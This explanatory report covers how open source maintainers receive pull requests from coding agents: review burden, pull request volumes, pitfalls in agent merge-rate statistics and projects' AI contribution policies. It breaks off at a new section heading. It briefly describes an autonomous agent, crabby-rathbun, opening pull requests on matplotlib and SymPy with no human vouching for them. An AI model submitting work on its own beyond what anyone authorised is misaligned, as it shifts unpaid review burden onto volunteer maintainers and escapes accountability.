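# How open source maintainers respond to machine-generated contributions, and what this means for the design of coding agents

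## How a change enters an open source project, and what now sends them

Open source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read the code, change it and pass it on. Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a hosting platform owned by Microsoft, and receive outside contributions there through pull requests. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, submitted for the project's maintainers to review. Maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, can accept or refuse changes, and the licence does not oblige them to accept any. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes contribution rules that increasingly protect the little time maintainers have for review.

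Programs have opened pull requests for about a decade. For most of that time they were bots that each did one fixed kind of task, such as updating a dependency (an outside library that the project relies on). Since 2025 they have also included coding agents, which use a language model to write code and run tools, and can open pull requests with little human help. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reported from GitHub's own figures that agents were starting 40% of the platform's pull requests by the autumn of 2026. Some maintainers routinely merge this work. Others ignore it, turn off the program that sent it or ban the account behind it.

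### From issue to merge

Suppose a small library that reads dates crashes on 29 February. A user who hits the crash opens an issue, an entry in the project's public list of bugs and requests. A maintainer may confirm the bug, ask how to reproduce it, or reply that the project does not intend to fix it. Someone then copies the repository (the code and its history), fixes the bug in the copy and, ideally, adds a test that fails without the fix. That person opens a pull request describing what the change does and why.

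Next, continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests each pull request. CI will catch a change that does not compile or that breaks an existing test. It will not show whether the fix treats the cause of the crash or merely hides it, or whether the project wants the change at all. A reviewer, usually a maintainer, has to judge that. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers work out what a change is for, assess its risks, ask for clarification and weigh the tests and other evidence. They comment, often on single lines. The contributor revises the change, CI runs again, and the reviewer rereads it.

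Finally, a maintainer either merges the pull request, which means accepting it into the project's code, or closes it. The merge rate, which many studies call the acceptance rate, is the share of pull requests that maintainers merge. Plenty of pull requests are neither merged nor closed, because the reviewer never answers or the contributor loses interest. Maintainers may also close a pull request for reasons other than bad code. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues of people whose contributions had been turned down. Common reasons were that someone else had already made the change or that it did not fit the project's direction. About 30% of those surveyed said the experience had discouraged them.

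After a merge the contributor can leave, and many do not stay long. In a count by Pinto and colleagues, casual contributors made up 48.98% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.73% of the commits (a commit is one saved set of edits). The maintainers remain responsible for the code, so they get the bug report if the leap-day fix breaks something else next year.

Who pays for the work varies. A company with an open source product pays its own engineers to write and review changes to it, and some outsiders send patches on their employer's time. In other projects, maintainers often review changes in their spare time. The hosting platform or a sponsor usually pays for the machine time for CI. The operator of a coding agent, meaning the person or organisation that runs it and answers for what it does, pays for the model. Nobody pays volunteer maintainers for the time and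 attention they spend finding out whether a change is acceptable.

### Bots, people with AI, and agents on their own

Bots are the most predictable machine senders. Maintainers install them, so they know what the bots will send and can turn them off. *AIDev* (2026) describes such tools as responding to well-defined triggers, within a narrow scope, using template text. The main problem they cause is notification fatigue, where people ignore automated messages because there are too many.

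Some people also use AI and submit the result under their own name. They range from a programmer who accepts a few suggested lines to one who types a request and submits whatever comes out. Either way, the maintainer sees an ordinary human account. Rahman and colleagues point out that reviewers rarely know how each line was produced, so they guess from the description, the tests, the commit history and the contributor's replies. Some projects therefore require disclosure, a statement from contributors that they used AI and how they used it.

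An agent that submits on its own has no person between it and the project. The best-known case is an agent that ran on OpenClaw, a program for autonomous agents, under the account name crabby-rathbun. It opened a pull request on matplotlib, a Python plotting library, on 9 February 2026, and another on the mathematics library SymPy two days later. According to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), no human vouched for the scope, quality or licensing of either pull request beforehand.

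That paper sorts AI contributions into four modes rather than the two just given: a human writes with AI help; an AI system writes the substance and a human reviews and submits it; an agent carries out a whole chain of steps and a human gives final approval; or an agent acts without meaningful approval of each action. The four modes are useful for drafting rules, since a rule about one leaves the others uncovered. For a maintainer reviewing a pull request, the bigger difference is between the last mode and the first three, where a person chose to send the change and can, at least in principle, answer questions about it. A person who approves an agent's work without reading it is little help to the reviewer.

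Some projects do draw this line. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of AI contribution policies (a project's written rules on whether and how contributors may use AI), found that 13.8% of these policies disallow autonomous agents. The code editor Zed, for example, states that "we don't accept contributions from autonomous agents".

Most research data cannot distinguish code that someone read before submitting from code that nobody read. Studies use the term "agent-authored pull requests" for those whose code was mainly written by a coding agent, regardless of who submitted them. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) found them by searching for traces such as a branch name that begins with "codex/" or a line that credits Claude as co-author. These traces identify the tool but don't show whether anyone read the code before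 it was submitted.

Automated contributors arrived in stages. Greenkeeper, a dependency-update bot for JavaScript packages, appeared in the mid-2010s, followed by Dependabot, which GitHub later bought. Program-repair bots took on the harder job of writing patches for bugs and failing builds. *AIDev* traces many rejections of both kinds of bots' contributions to volume, false alarms and brittle patches. Coding agents came next. Li and colleagues date the release of Devin to December 2024, Claude Code to February 2025 and OpenAI's Codex to May 2025, and in under two months Codex alone had opened more than 400,000 pull requests in open source repositories. GitHub (2026), in a statement on its outages, dates a further sharp acceleration to the second half of December 2025. The company had set out that October to expand its capacity tenfold, and by February it was designing for a thirtyfold expansion.

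### Invited and uninvited contributions

A contribution is invited if somebody with authority over the project asked for it, for example by installing a bot, assigning an issue to an agent, or running an agent on code they own. It is uninvited if an outsider decided to make it. Either kind can come from a person or a machine.

Many projects label easy issues as suitable for newcomers, but these labels don't necessarily invite contributions from agents. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* notes that projects reserve some of that work to help people learn, and an agent that completes it takes that chance away from a newcomer.

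*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests that fix performance problems. When the person running an agent can also merge its pull requests, projects accept its fixes as they would a maintainer's own work. But someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 53% of the humans'. Projects merged 95% of the agents' pull requests that had this approval and 96% of the humans'.

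Being able to merge one's own pull requests makes a large difference for humans too. In the same data, third parties approved only 17 of the 162 human pull requests at the software company Airbyte. The project still accepted 152, because the submitters merged 136 of the unapproved ones themselves.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that submitters themselves merged 77.51% of the agent pull requests that were merged, compared with 57.63% of the human ones. Merging requires write access to the repository, so most successful agent work comes from insiders. Neither study directly recorded whether pull requests were invited, and an insider's agent can still annoy the insider's colleagues. Even so, a high overall merge rate for agent pull requests is poor evidence of how a project will receive one when the submitter is an outsider.

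### Why writing got cheap and reviewing did not

Before pull requests, contributors joined a project's mailing list, learned its customs, formatted a patch correctly and argued for it. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* calls this friction a natural, if imperfect, filter. It worked because effort is hard to fake, and someone indifferent would not have spent a weekend on a patch. Someone who did probably cared what happened to it, had learned something about the code, and would come back to answer questions. A reviewer could therefore infer commitment from the work without knowing the person.

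The filter never guaranteed good code, and it kept out people with something to offer. Projects spent years weakening it, in part by adopting pull requests. Maintainers also received unwanted contributions before language models. According to the same GitHub article, Mozilla and GNOME built triage systems because most bug reports needed sorting before anyone could use them, and automated scanners were already sending maintainers waves of reports. Contributors have long been motivated by things like learning, visibility or a line on a CV, and maintainers have long asked, in GitHub's wording, "Are you really trying to help me, or just help yourself?"

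With a coding agent, contributors can send a tidy patch with tests and a fluent description with almost no effort, whether or not they care about the project. Li and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot finished half of its pull requests within 13 minutes. One developer in their data submitted 164 agent-authored pull requests in three days, after writing 176 without an agent over three years. If each review took half an hour, reviewing those 164 pull requests would take 82 hours.

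Getting the code sooner does little to shorten that half hour. The reviewer still has to understand the problem, check what else depends on the changed lines, and decide whether the project should carry this code for years. Some evidence suggests that agents' work takes longer to review. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which humans went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

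They also separate correctness from what they call reviewability. A correct change can be hard to review if it arrives with no rationale, no evidence of testing and no one to answer for it, while an unfinished one can be easy to review if it sets out its purpose and its doubts. In their survey of 239 practitioners, AI authorship alone was not grounds for rejection. What respondents minded was having to supply the explanation and checking that the sender had left out. (Maintainers' blunter term for low-value AI-generated contributions is "AI slop".)

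AI agents already review pull requests as well as write them. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which automated agents did a substantial part of the review that AI-generated pull requests received, though many got no review at all. Reviewing for bugs is therefore probably taking less human effort. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* asserts that reviewing a pull request "still takes a human about as long as it ever did", but gives no measurement. The claim is most convincing for decisions about the project's direction. A second agent can check whether the leap-day fix works, but the maintainers have to decide whether the library should keep supporting that calendar format, and they have to live with the decision.

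### How many pull requests there are

The same GitHub article is the source of the widely used figure that over 90 million pull requests a month were being merged by about June 2026, roughly 3.6 times the count of about 25 million in January 2023. Both numbers exclude pull requests that maintainers closed without merging or left open, so they omit much of the reviewing that volunteers complain about.

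Between those two dates, GitHub's yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2025), reported 43.2 million pull requests merged a month for 2025. The 2026 edition, as summarized in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026), counts 1.3 billion in the twelve months to 30 September 2026, or about 108 million a month.

GitHub attributes a pull request to an agent if an agent wrote the first draft, whether or not the request was merged. It counted 110 million of these in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. These figures imply a total of roughly 108 million pull requests in March and fewer than 275 million in September, so detected agents account for more than half of the growth. The actual contribution of agents is larger because, as Rojas notes, GitHub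 can count only the agents it detects.

Much of this activity never reaches a volunteer. GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, as EconoTimes points out, and they count activity whether or not the software is useful. Even in public repositories, most agent work has gone to obscure projects. Of the 456,535 agent-authored pull requests that Li and colleagues had collected by June 2025, only 7,122, or 1.6%, were in repositories with at least 500 stars (a star is a user's bookmark, and a rough gauge of popularity). That share may have changed since then. Contributions to public projects more than doubled in the latest year, to 2.5 billion, according to Rojas.

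The load on any one project depends more on how many strangers take an interest in it than on these totals. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a widely used package manager, told GitHub that enthusiastic users had long been sending many pull requests that each needed nearly the same review, and that AI had sped this up. OpenClaw, the software behind the matplotlib agent, received so many pull requests that its maintainers built bots to fight the spam.

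## How to read the acceptance rates of agent-authored pull requests

Published merge rates for coding agents range from 45% to about 95%, partly because the agents differ in quality and partly because studies count pull requests differently. Studies also combine pull requests that strangers reviewed with ones that the agent's own operator merged within minutes. Anyone using a merge rate to choose an agent, or to predict how a project will receive one, needs to know how the study counted pull requests and who reviewed them.

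### What the rate counts

Researchers agree on how to count merged pull requests, because GitHub records each merge, but they disagree about whether the total should include pull requests that are still open. Suppose an agent opens 100 pull requests, and maintainers merge 50, close 20 without merging them and never answer the other 30. The merge rate is 71% if the researcher leaves out the open pull requests and 50% if the researcher includes them.

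Studies differ on whether the acceptance rate includes pull requests that are still open. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) counts only pull requests that have a closing date, while Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, divide by all the pull requests the agents submitted. Excluding open pull requests avoids counting recent ones as failures when reviewers may not have reached them yet. But it also excludes those that maintainers have decided to ignore, which is a common way for pull requests to fail. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2022 study of abandoned pull requests in which contributors most often blamed silence from the maintainers.

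One way around this is to give every pull request the same amount of time to be merged. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, counted a pull request as merged if someone merged it within seven days of its creation, and collected the data at least seven days after the newest one was created.

### The AIDev dataset

Most published rates come from AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues built from the traces agents leave: branch names, co-author lines and, for Devin, a bot account. Most of the studies use the version that runs to 1 August 2025, which has 932,791 pull requests by five agents from 116,211 repositories. Hua describes another release, which runs to 31 March 2026 and has 7,685,281 pull requests by six agents.

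Researchers mostly work with a small subset of *AIDev*, which provides reviews, comments, code changes and event histories only for repositories with more than 100 stars. These 2,807 repositories have 33,596 agent-authored pull requests, or 3.6% of the total. The first version used a cutoff of 500 stars, so figures from the two subsets aren't interchangeable. Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests and Claude Code only 459. An average over all agents in this subset therefore mostly reflects Codex, and a figure for Claude Code rests on a small sample.

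The agents also mostly worked in different repositories. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), only 8.3% of the repositories in the subset received pull requests from two or more of the five agents. Comparing Codex with Devin therefore mostly means comparing projects that used Codex with projects that used Devin.

Researchers who identify agent-authored pull requests by searching for traces miss those that have none. Hua sampled 1,219 merged pull requests whose commits named a Claude model and found that about 22% had no Claude line in the description, so a search of descriptions alone would have missed them. Undetected agent work can end up in the comparison group, so a reported rate for "human" pull requests is the rate for those in which the researchers found no sign of an agent.

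### Rates by agent

The most quoted acceptance rates for the popular-repository subset come from *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026), which excludes open pull requests. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran used the same subset but included open pull requests, and got lower figures for every agent. The difference between the two papers' totals gives the number of pull requests still open, which can be used to calculate an acceptance rate over all submitted pull requests that neither paper reports.

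| Agent | Submitted | Still open | Merged, of those closed (Nakashima and colleagues) | Merged, of all submitted (calculated) | Average over task types (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 806 | 85.8% | 83% | 83% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 194 | 74.6% | 65% | 67% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 79 | 71.3% | 59% | 66% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 154 | 55.5% | 54% | 55% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 1,079 | 55.0% | 43% | 45% |

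For comparison, Nakashima and colleagues give 82.6% for 6,149 human pull requests, a little below Codex and well above the other four.

The last two columns differ because Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran calculated a rate for each type of task and then averaged those rates with equal weight. Claude Code's eight pull requests on build configuration, of which projects merged 88%, count for as much as its 250 for new features, of which they merged 57%. That raises its average from 59% to 66%. Equal weighting stops an agent from looking good merely because its users gave it easy work, but with only eight pull requests in a category, the result is very noisy.

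Devin and Copilot have similar rates in the third numerical column but differ by 11 points in the fourth, because they handle unanswered pull requests differently. Devin closes its own after a week without activity, and Nakashima and colleagues attribute 32.1% of the Devin rejections they sampled to inactivity. Copilot's stay open, so the researchers left them out. If Devin had also left its inactive pull requests open, and the sample is typical, its rate in the fourth column would be about 65% instead of 55.5%, with no change in the quality of its code.

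Differences in task mix also affect acceptance rates. Bug fixes were 40% of Copilot's pull requests and 20% of Codex's. But task mix doesn't explain Codex's lead, because Codex had the highest rate in eight of the ten task types. Who merged the pull requests might explain it. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran found no review comments on 98.2% of Codex's pull requests.

### The same people with and without Claude Code

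A better comparison keeps the people and the projects constant. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares pull requests made with Claude Code to other pull requests that the same developers had sent to the same projects.

The study searched for pull requests whose descriptions contained the phrase "Generated with Claude Code", in repositories with at least 10 stars, between 24 February and 30 April 2025. It found 797 and excluded the 54 that were still open. It then matched the rest with an equal number of human pull requests by the same authors in the same repositories, going back as far as April 2024 when necessary. Another 176 were excluded because there were too few human pull requests to match them, which left 567 of each kind, from 157 projects.

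Projects merged 475 of the agent pull requests (83.8%) and 516 of the human ones (91.0%). The seven-point gap is statistically significant, though with samples of this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 11 points.

Among merged pull requests, those from agents and humans were merged about as quickly and revised about as often. The median time to merge was 1.23 hours for agent pull requests and 1.04 hours for human ones, which was not a significant difference. A single commit made up 54.9% of the merged agent pull requests and 58.5% of the human ones, which Watanabe and colleagues take to mean that nobody revised them. This difference could also be due to chance. Revised pull requests of both kinds had a median of two further commits, and Claude was credited as a co-author of revisions in 41.1% of the revised agent pull requests.

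A single commit is only a rough sign that a change went in as first submitted. An author can rewrite the original commit after a reviewer complains, which leaves one commit in the history. A reviewer can also let flaws through.

Watanabe and colleagues matched pull requests by author and project, but they could not match them by task, because the developers had chosen which tasks to give Claude Code. Among the merged pull requests the researchers classified by hand, 18.8% of the agent ones involved tests, against 4.5% of the human ones, and 39.9% combined several purposes, against 12.2%. The median agent pull request also added twice as many lines as the median human one. The seven-point gap is therefore between the work these developers did with Claude Code and the work they did without it, not between an agent and a human given the same task.

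The matching also excluded newcomers whose first contribution to a project was agent-written, because an author needed enough pull requests to the same project without the agent. The remaining authors were regular contributors, which is consistent with the median wait of about an hour. *VeeReview* (2026) had the same problem with AIDev, where 2,194 of 3,760 sampled agent pull requests had no eligible human counterpart in their repository. The excluded pull requests are probably the ones that maintainers worried about unsolicited agent work would most like to know about.

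### Rates in 2026

All of these rates come from agents that their makers have since replaced. Anthropic alone upgraded its Opus and Sonnet models eight times between February and September 2026. Some of the projects receiving the pull requests have changed too. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that merge rates rose over time for some kinds of agent work, such as user interfaces, and fell for others.

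Hua's figures, the most recent, are much higher. They cover public pull requests made with Claude Code in 2026. Developers who were about to move to a new model had 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days and 77.1% within one hour. In the week before the move, 83.8% of these developers had all their pull requests merged.

The high acceptance rates mostly reflect developers accepting their own agents' work, so they don't show that maintainers have come to accept agents or that the code is so good that maintainers rarely refuse it. Hua checked who did the merging in a sample of 2,019 pull requests. Pull request authors did 95% of it themselves, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour.

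When people merge nearly every pull request they open, the merge rate isn't useful for telling models apart. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users fell back on Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks. Hua found that the same developers' merge rate was only 1.4 points higher when they had Fable 5 than when they didn't, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The merge rate didn't rise after five ordinary upgrades either.

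Hua reads this as evidence that higher benchmark scores did not lead to more completed work. That may be right, since neither the share merged within an hour, which had room to rise, nor the number of merged pull requests per week increased. But if the stronger model's advantage is that it writes code an independent reviewer would accept more readily, that advantage could not show up in data where authors merge their own work, and Hua grants that the estimates would then be too small.

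### Who does the merging

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* found that self-merging was already common in 2025. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) examined how many people handled each agent pull request in popular repositories between May and July 2025. In 19,488 of 25,264 cases (77%, although the paper prints 78.9%), one person both reviewed the change and committed code to it. In another 2,476, one person reviewed the change without committing code. Larger projects spread the work across people a little more, but having one person handle a pull request was the most common pattern in projects of every size.

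The word "reviewed" may overstate the scrutiny some of these pull requests received. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that in the AIDev subset from which Raida and Hou took their data, only 24.2% of agent pull requests received a formal review, and 39.7% drew any review or comment from an account other than the author's. Many of the lone reviewers probably left no trace except the merge itself, and the data can't show how much of the code they read first.

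Raida told Help Net Security, in *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, that projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled. The similar rates are weak evidence that self-merging does little to raise the rate, because the second group includes close colleagues reviewing each other's agents. The work also differed, with new features the most common type in the first group and bug fixes in the second. The reviewer's independence from the operator matters more than the number of people involved.

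Maintainers are much less likely to merge pull requests from outsiders, whether or not AI is involved. In Galaxy, a community platform for scientific computing, *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) found a merge rate of 50.95% for pull requests from external authors and 87.35% for the rest. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2014 analysis of 659,501 pull requests in which an author's earlier dealings with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. An agent therefore has an advantage unrelated to its code if its users mostly work on their own projects.

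The two settings are hard to separate in public data. GitHub labels each author's relationship to a repository, but authors with no listed relationship had merged 94% of their merged pull requests themselves. Hua had expected other people to merge them. GitHub's public interface does not show private organisation membership or every permission a collaborator has, so many apparent outsiders were able to merge.

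Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, notes that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Codex and Claude Code use the developer's. If a developer asks Copilot for a fix and then merges it, the account names differ and the merge looks like independent approval. Comparing account names will therefore undercount self-merges for Copilot and Devin.

### Before the pull request and after it

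A merge rate counts only pull requests that were opened. A developer running Claude Code on a laptop can discard a bad result and try again, so only the version they keep becomes public. If an agent opens a pull request as soon as it finishes, its failed attempts are public too. This may partly explain why the two agents with their own bot accounts had the lowest merge rates in the 2025 data. None of the studies has a record of discarded attempts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

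Some pull requests were never meant to be merged. Nakashima and colleagues found authors who had opened a pull request just to see how an agent would handle it, and 5.4% of the rejected pull requests in the Watanabe comparison were opened only to trigger automated checks. Closing one of these counts as a rejection even though no maintainer refused anything.

Researchers usually cannot tell which closures were real refusals. Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each agent and 109 from humans, and found no clear reason in 67.9% of them. Watanabe and colleagues found none for 64.1% of rejected Claude Code pull requests. *Merged, Not Measured* cites another inspection, of 717 closed agent pull requests, in which only 33% had no observable reason, so the share depends heavily on what the reader counts as a reason. Rejected human pull requests often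 lack a clear reason too (62.4% in the Nakashima sample), so an unexplained closure is weak evidence of hostility to AI. In some cases the pull request's author closed it on the day it was opened, without any discussion.

The merge rate also leaves out what happens after the merge. If an agent's fix for the leap-day crash breaks the library's handling of time zones, it still counts as a success. Hua looked for reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) and found that developers had reverted 17 of 5,878 merged pull requests, or 0.3%, within 30 days. This suggests that serious breakage is rare, but the search found only reverts submitted as pull requests with "revert" in the title, and most bad code is probably repaired rather than undone. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes which found that a merge is a weak indicator of the quality of the code afterwards. *Who Finishes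 the Job?* (2026) examines what agents leave unfinished and who then repairs it.

### How a better agent can have a lower rate

An invented example shows how much the mix of projects can affect acceptance rates. Two agents open 1,000 pull requests each. Agent A's operators use it mainly on their own projects, while Agent B's operators send most of its pull requests to other people's projects.

| Invented data | Operators' own projects | Other people's projects | Overall |
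|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 810 of 900 merged (90%) | 40 of 100 merged (40%) | 850 of 1,000 merged (85%) |
| Agent B | 276 of 300 merged (92%) | 315 of 700 merged (45%) | 591 of 1,000 merged (59.1%) |

Agent B does better in both settings, and its overall rate is 26 points lower. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = *w* × (rate on own projects) + (1 − *w*) × (rate on other people's projects)

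Here *w* is the share of an agent's pull requests that go to its operators' own projects, which is 0.9 for Agent A and 0.3 for Agent B. These shares affect the overall rates more than anything else does. Even if Agent B's operators merged all 300 pull requests on their own projects, its overall rate would only reach 61.5%. If each agent had split its pull requests equally between its operators' projects and other projects, the overall rate would be 65% for Agent A and 68.5% for Agent B.

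Hua found a milder case in real data from seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026. The merge rate was 91.7% for pull requests naming the older Opus 4.8 and 89.2% for those naming the stronger Fable 5. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, the difference shrank to 0.9 points, small enough to be due to chance. Most of the original gap came from differences in which developers used each model and in which repositories.

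### What to measure instead

The most useful figure for designers of a contributing agent is its merge rate on projects where neither the agent nor its operator has permission to merge. Outside researchers have to guess at this rate from account labels, but the company running the agent knows who launched each task and can check that person's permissions. The company also knows how many attempts the person discarded, which no public dataset contains.

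Every pull request should get the same waiting period, say 30 days, and the report should separate four outcomes: a maintainer merged it, a maintainer refused it, the operator withdrew it, or nobody answered. That would have prevented the false tie between Devin and Copilot. The rate also needs a baseline from the same project. An agent with a 50% merge rate does as well as other outsiders on Galaxy, where they succeed about half the time, but the same rate would be poor in a project that accepts nine in ten outside contributions.

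Even this figure leaves out the time maintainers spend on review. In the invented example, Agent B is better than Agent A, but it also sent maintainers 385 pull requests that they did not merge, while Agent A sent 60. Reviewer time per merged change includes the time spent on these. It is the total time maintainers spend on an agent's pull requests, merged or not, divided by the number they merge. If each review takes half an hour, maintainers spend 350 hours on Agent B's pull requests and merge 315, which is 67 minutes per merged change. For Agent A, it is 75 minutes. If Agent B's designers then made it hold back 300 of the pull requests that were going to fail, its figure would drop to 38 minutes, even though the merged code would be no better.

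GitHub doesn't record how long anyone spends reading, so this measure takes some work to collect. Counting comments is a poor substitute. An agent's pull request may have none because it was easy to review or because nobody reviewed it. Comments also seem to mean different things for different authors. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of a merge for human pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agents'. A designer would do better to ask a sample of maintainers how long they spent, and to count the rounds of revision and the commits maintainers had to add.

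Merged changes also need to be tracked for some months, by looking for later fixes to the same lines as well as formal reverts. It matters who makes those fixes, because the project loses much less if the operator repairs the code than if a volunteer has to.

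## Finding out whether the contribution is allowed

Many projects refuse some kinds of contribution, no matter how good the code is. Before an agent writes code for someone else's project, it should find out whether the project accepts this change from this kind of contributor. It has to find the project's rules, then check that nobody has claimed or reserved the issue.

### Where projects keep their rules

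Some projects keep their AI contribution policy in a dedicated file, usually called AI_POLICY.md. More put it in CONTRIBUTING.md, the general guide for contributors, and a few use AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read for instructions when they start work on a repository. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched all three kinds of file in the 2,000 most-starred active repositories on GitHub and found policies in 245. Of these, 228 had one in a contribution guide, 34 in an agent file and 33 in a dedicated file, and some had more than one. An agent that read only its own instruction file would have missed most of these policies, though the researchers may have undercounted those in agent files because they checked only agent files containing the word "policy".

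The rules can also be elsewhere. *To Ban or not to Ban* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of 67 projects and communities, found them in security policies, in templates for issues and pull requests, and in announcements. The programming language Zig has its AI rules in its code of conduct. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) examined 209 projects and found that some, including the download tool curl, had made their most important statements in blog posts or other informal channels. An agent should therefore follow the links in the contribution guide and look for an organisation-wide policy as well as one for the repository.

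An agent can misjudge a project's policy if it reads only one relevant sentence. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires AI tools to read all the process documentation before they start, and not to "rely on isolated parts found by keyword search." *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) quotes the guide for FastAPI, a Python web framework, as encouraging contributors to use any tools they want, including AI. Robles and German quote the same project as writing, "Do not send low-effort or AI-generated PRs." The two statements are compatible, because FastAPI objects to contributions made without meaningful human judgement. But an agent that found only one of them would think that FastAPI either allows any use of AI or bans it.

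The agent also has to read the current version, because what a model learned about a project in training, or saved from an earlier visit, may already be wrong. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated policy files and found that projects had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised 51% at least once. Most of the revisions that came with an explanation tightened quality checks, disclosure or accountability. NetBox, a tool for documenting networks, instead dropped its ban on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance for agents. The kernel's rules also changed within months. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reported that, under the version released with Linux 7.0, patches made with AI help should carry an "Assisted-by" tag. The later copy has no such rule.

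### What the policies permit

Hora and colleagues added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations to the 245 from popular repositories, and classified all 281 by hand. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 30 policies and agreed on 90% of the labels. The counts below come from their study.

| Activity | Policies with a rule | Permit or encourage AI | Forbid AI |
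|---|---|---|---|
| Code contributions | 276 | 234 | 42 |
| Comments, reviews and other communication | 119 | 41 | 78 |
| Issues, bug reports and security reports | 88 | 47 | 41 |

For code, 83.3% of the 281 policies permit or encourage AI and 14.9% forbid it. Fewer than half have any rule on communication, but about two-thirds of those that do forbid AI there. Robles and German found several projects, including NumPy and SciPy, that accept disclosed AI code but not AI-written issue descriptions. They say this is because a project can test code, whereas a report of a nonexistent bug looks like a real one until somebody spends time trying to reproduce it. An agent may therefore be allowed to write a fix but not to write the issue or answer the reviewer.

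The 83.3% is also a poor guide to how projects treat agents that work alone. Of the policies, 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, meaning that a person has reviewed and tested the change, understands it and can answer questions about it. Only three policies accept full automation. An overlapping 43.4% make the human contributor accountable for the submission, and no policy states that accountability is unnecessary. Hora and colleagues counted 26 explicit rules against autonomous agents, which is 13.8% of the 188 countermeasures they recorded but only about 9% of the policies. A project with no such rule may still exclude these agents by requiring a person who understands the code.

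An earlier study by Hora and Robbes covered 118 policies from 1,000 repositories and found that 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 22% discouraged them and 74% required a human in the loop. The later study takes its higher figure of 83.3% as a sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive. The increase is weak evidence that they are becoming more permissive, because a difference of five points could easily be chance in a sample of 118, and "discouraged" is a broader category than "forbidden". The later study also searched agent files, which AI-friendly projects are more likely to have. Bans are more common in other samples. For example, 36% of the projects on a volunteer-curated list used by Robles and German prohibited AI.

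Projects' rules differ widely. Zig's *Code of Conduct* has one of the broadest bans: "No LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose." It also forbids using language models to find bugs, fix spelling or translate a comment. A person who rewrites an agent's bug report in their own words still breaks the rule. The ban covers only the project's own spaces, so people can use AI on their own copies of Zig.

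The Linux kernel's rules allow AI-assisted patches, but the human submitter must review the code and take full responsibility for it. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. AI agents must not add that line, because "only humans can legally certify" the DCO. When an assistant finds and fixes a bug, it prepares everything for the submitter but "must never send anything itself".

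LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, lets contributors use any tool, but "there must be a human in the loop". Contributors have to read everything the model wrote before asking anyone else to review it. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* describes a rise in "LLM-assisted nuisance contributions" during 2025, after which the project adopted this rule. The policy bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, and gives GitHub's @claude agent as an example.

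Other projects have rules about agent autonomy. The Python package manager uv has the rule "We do not allow autonomous agents." Instructions addressed to agents in llama.cpp, which is software for running models, tell any that operate without human oversight "do not contribute to this repository". JabRef, a reference manager, restricts agents even when a person is present. According to Yang and colleagues, its AGENTS.md forbids agents to write entire pull requests or automate their submission.

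Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich analysed 385 policies and studied their effects on projects. Hora and colleagues summarise the benefits as greater maintainer engagement, more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion in review. Rahman and colleagues describe the findings more cautiously, as associations, and also mention differences in code quality. The cautious reading seems right, because maintainers who write a policy may already have been more engaged.

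### Whether the issue is available

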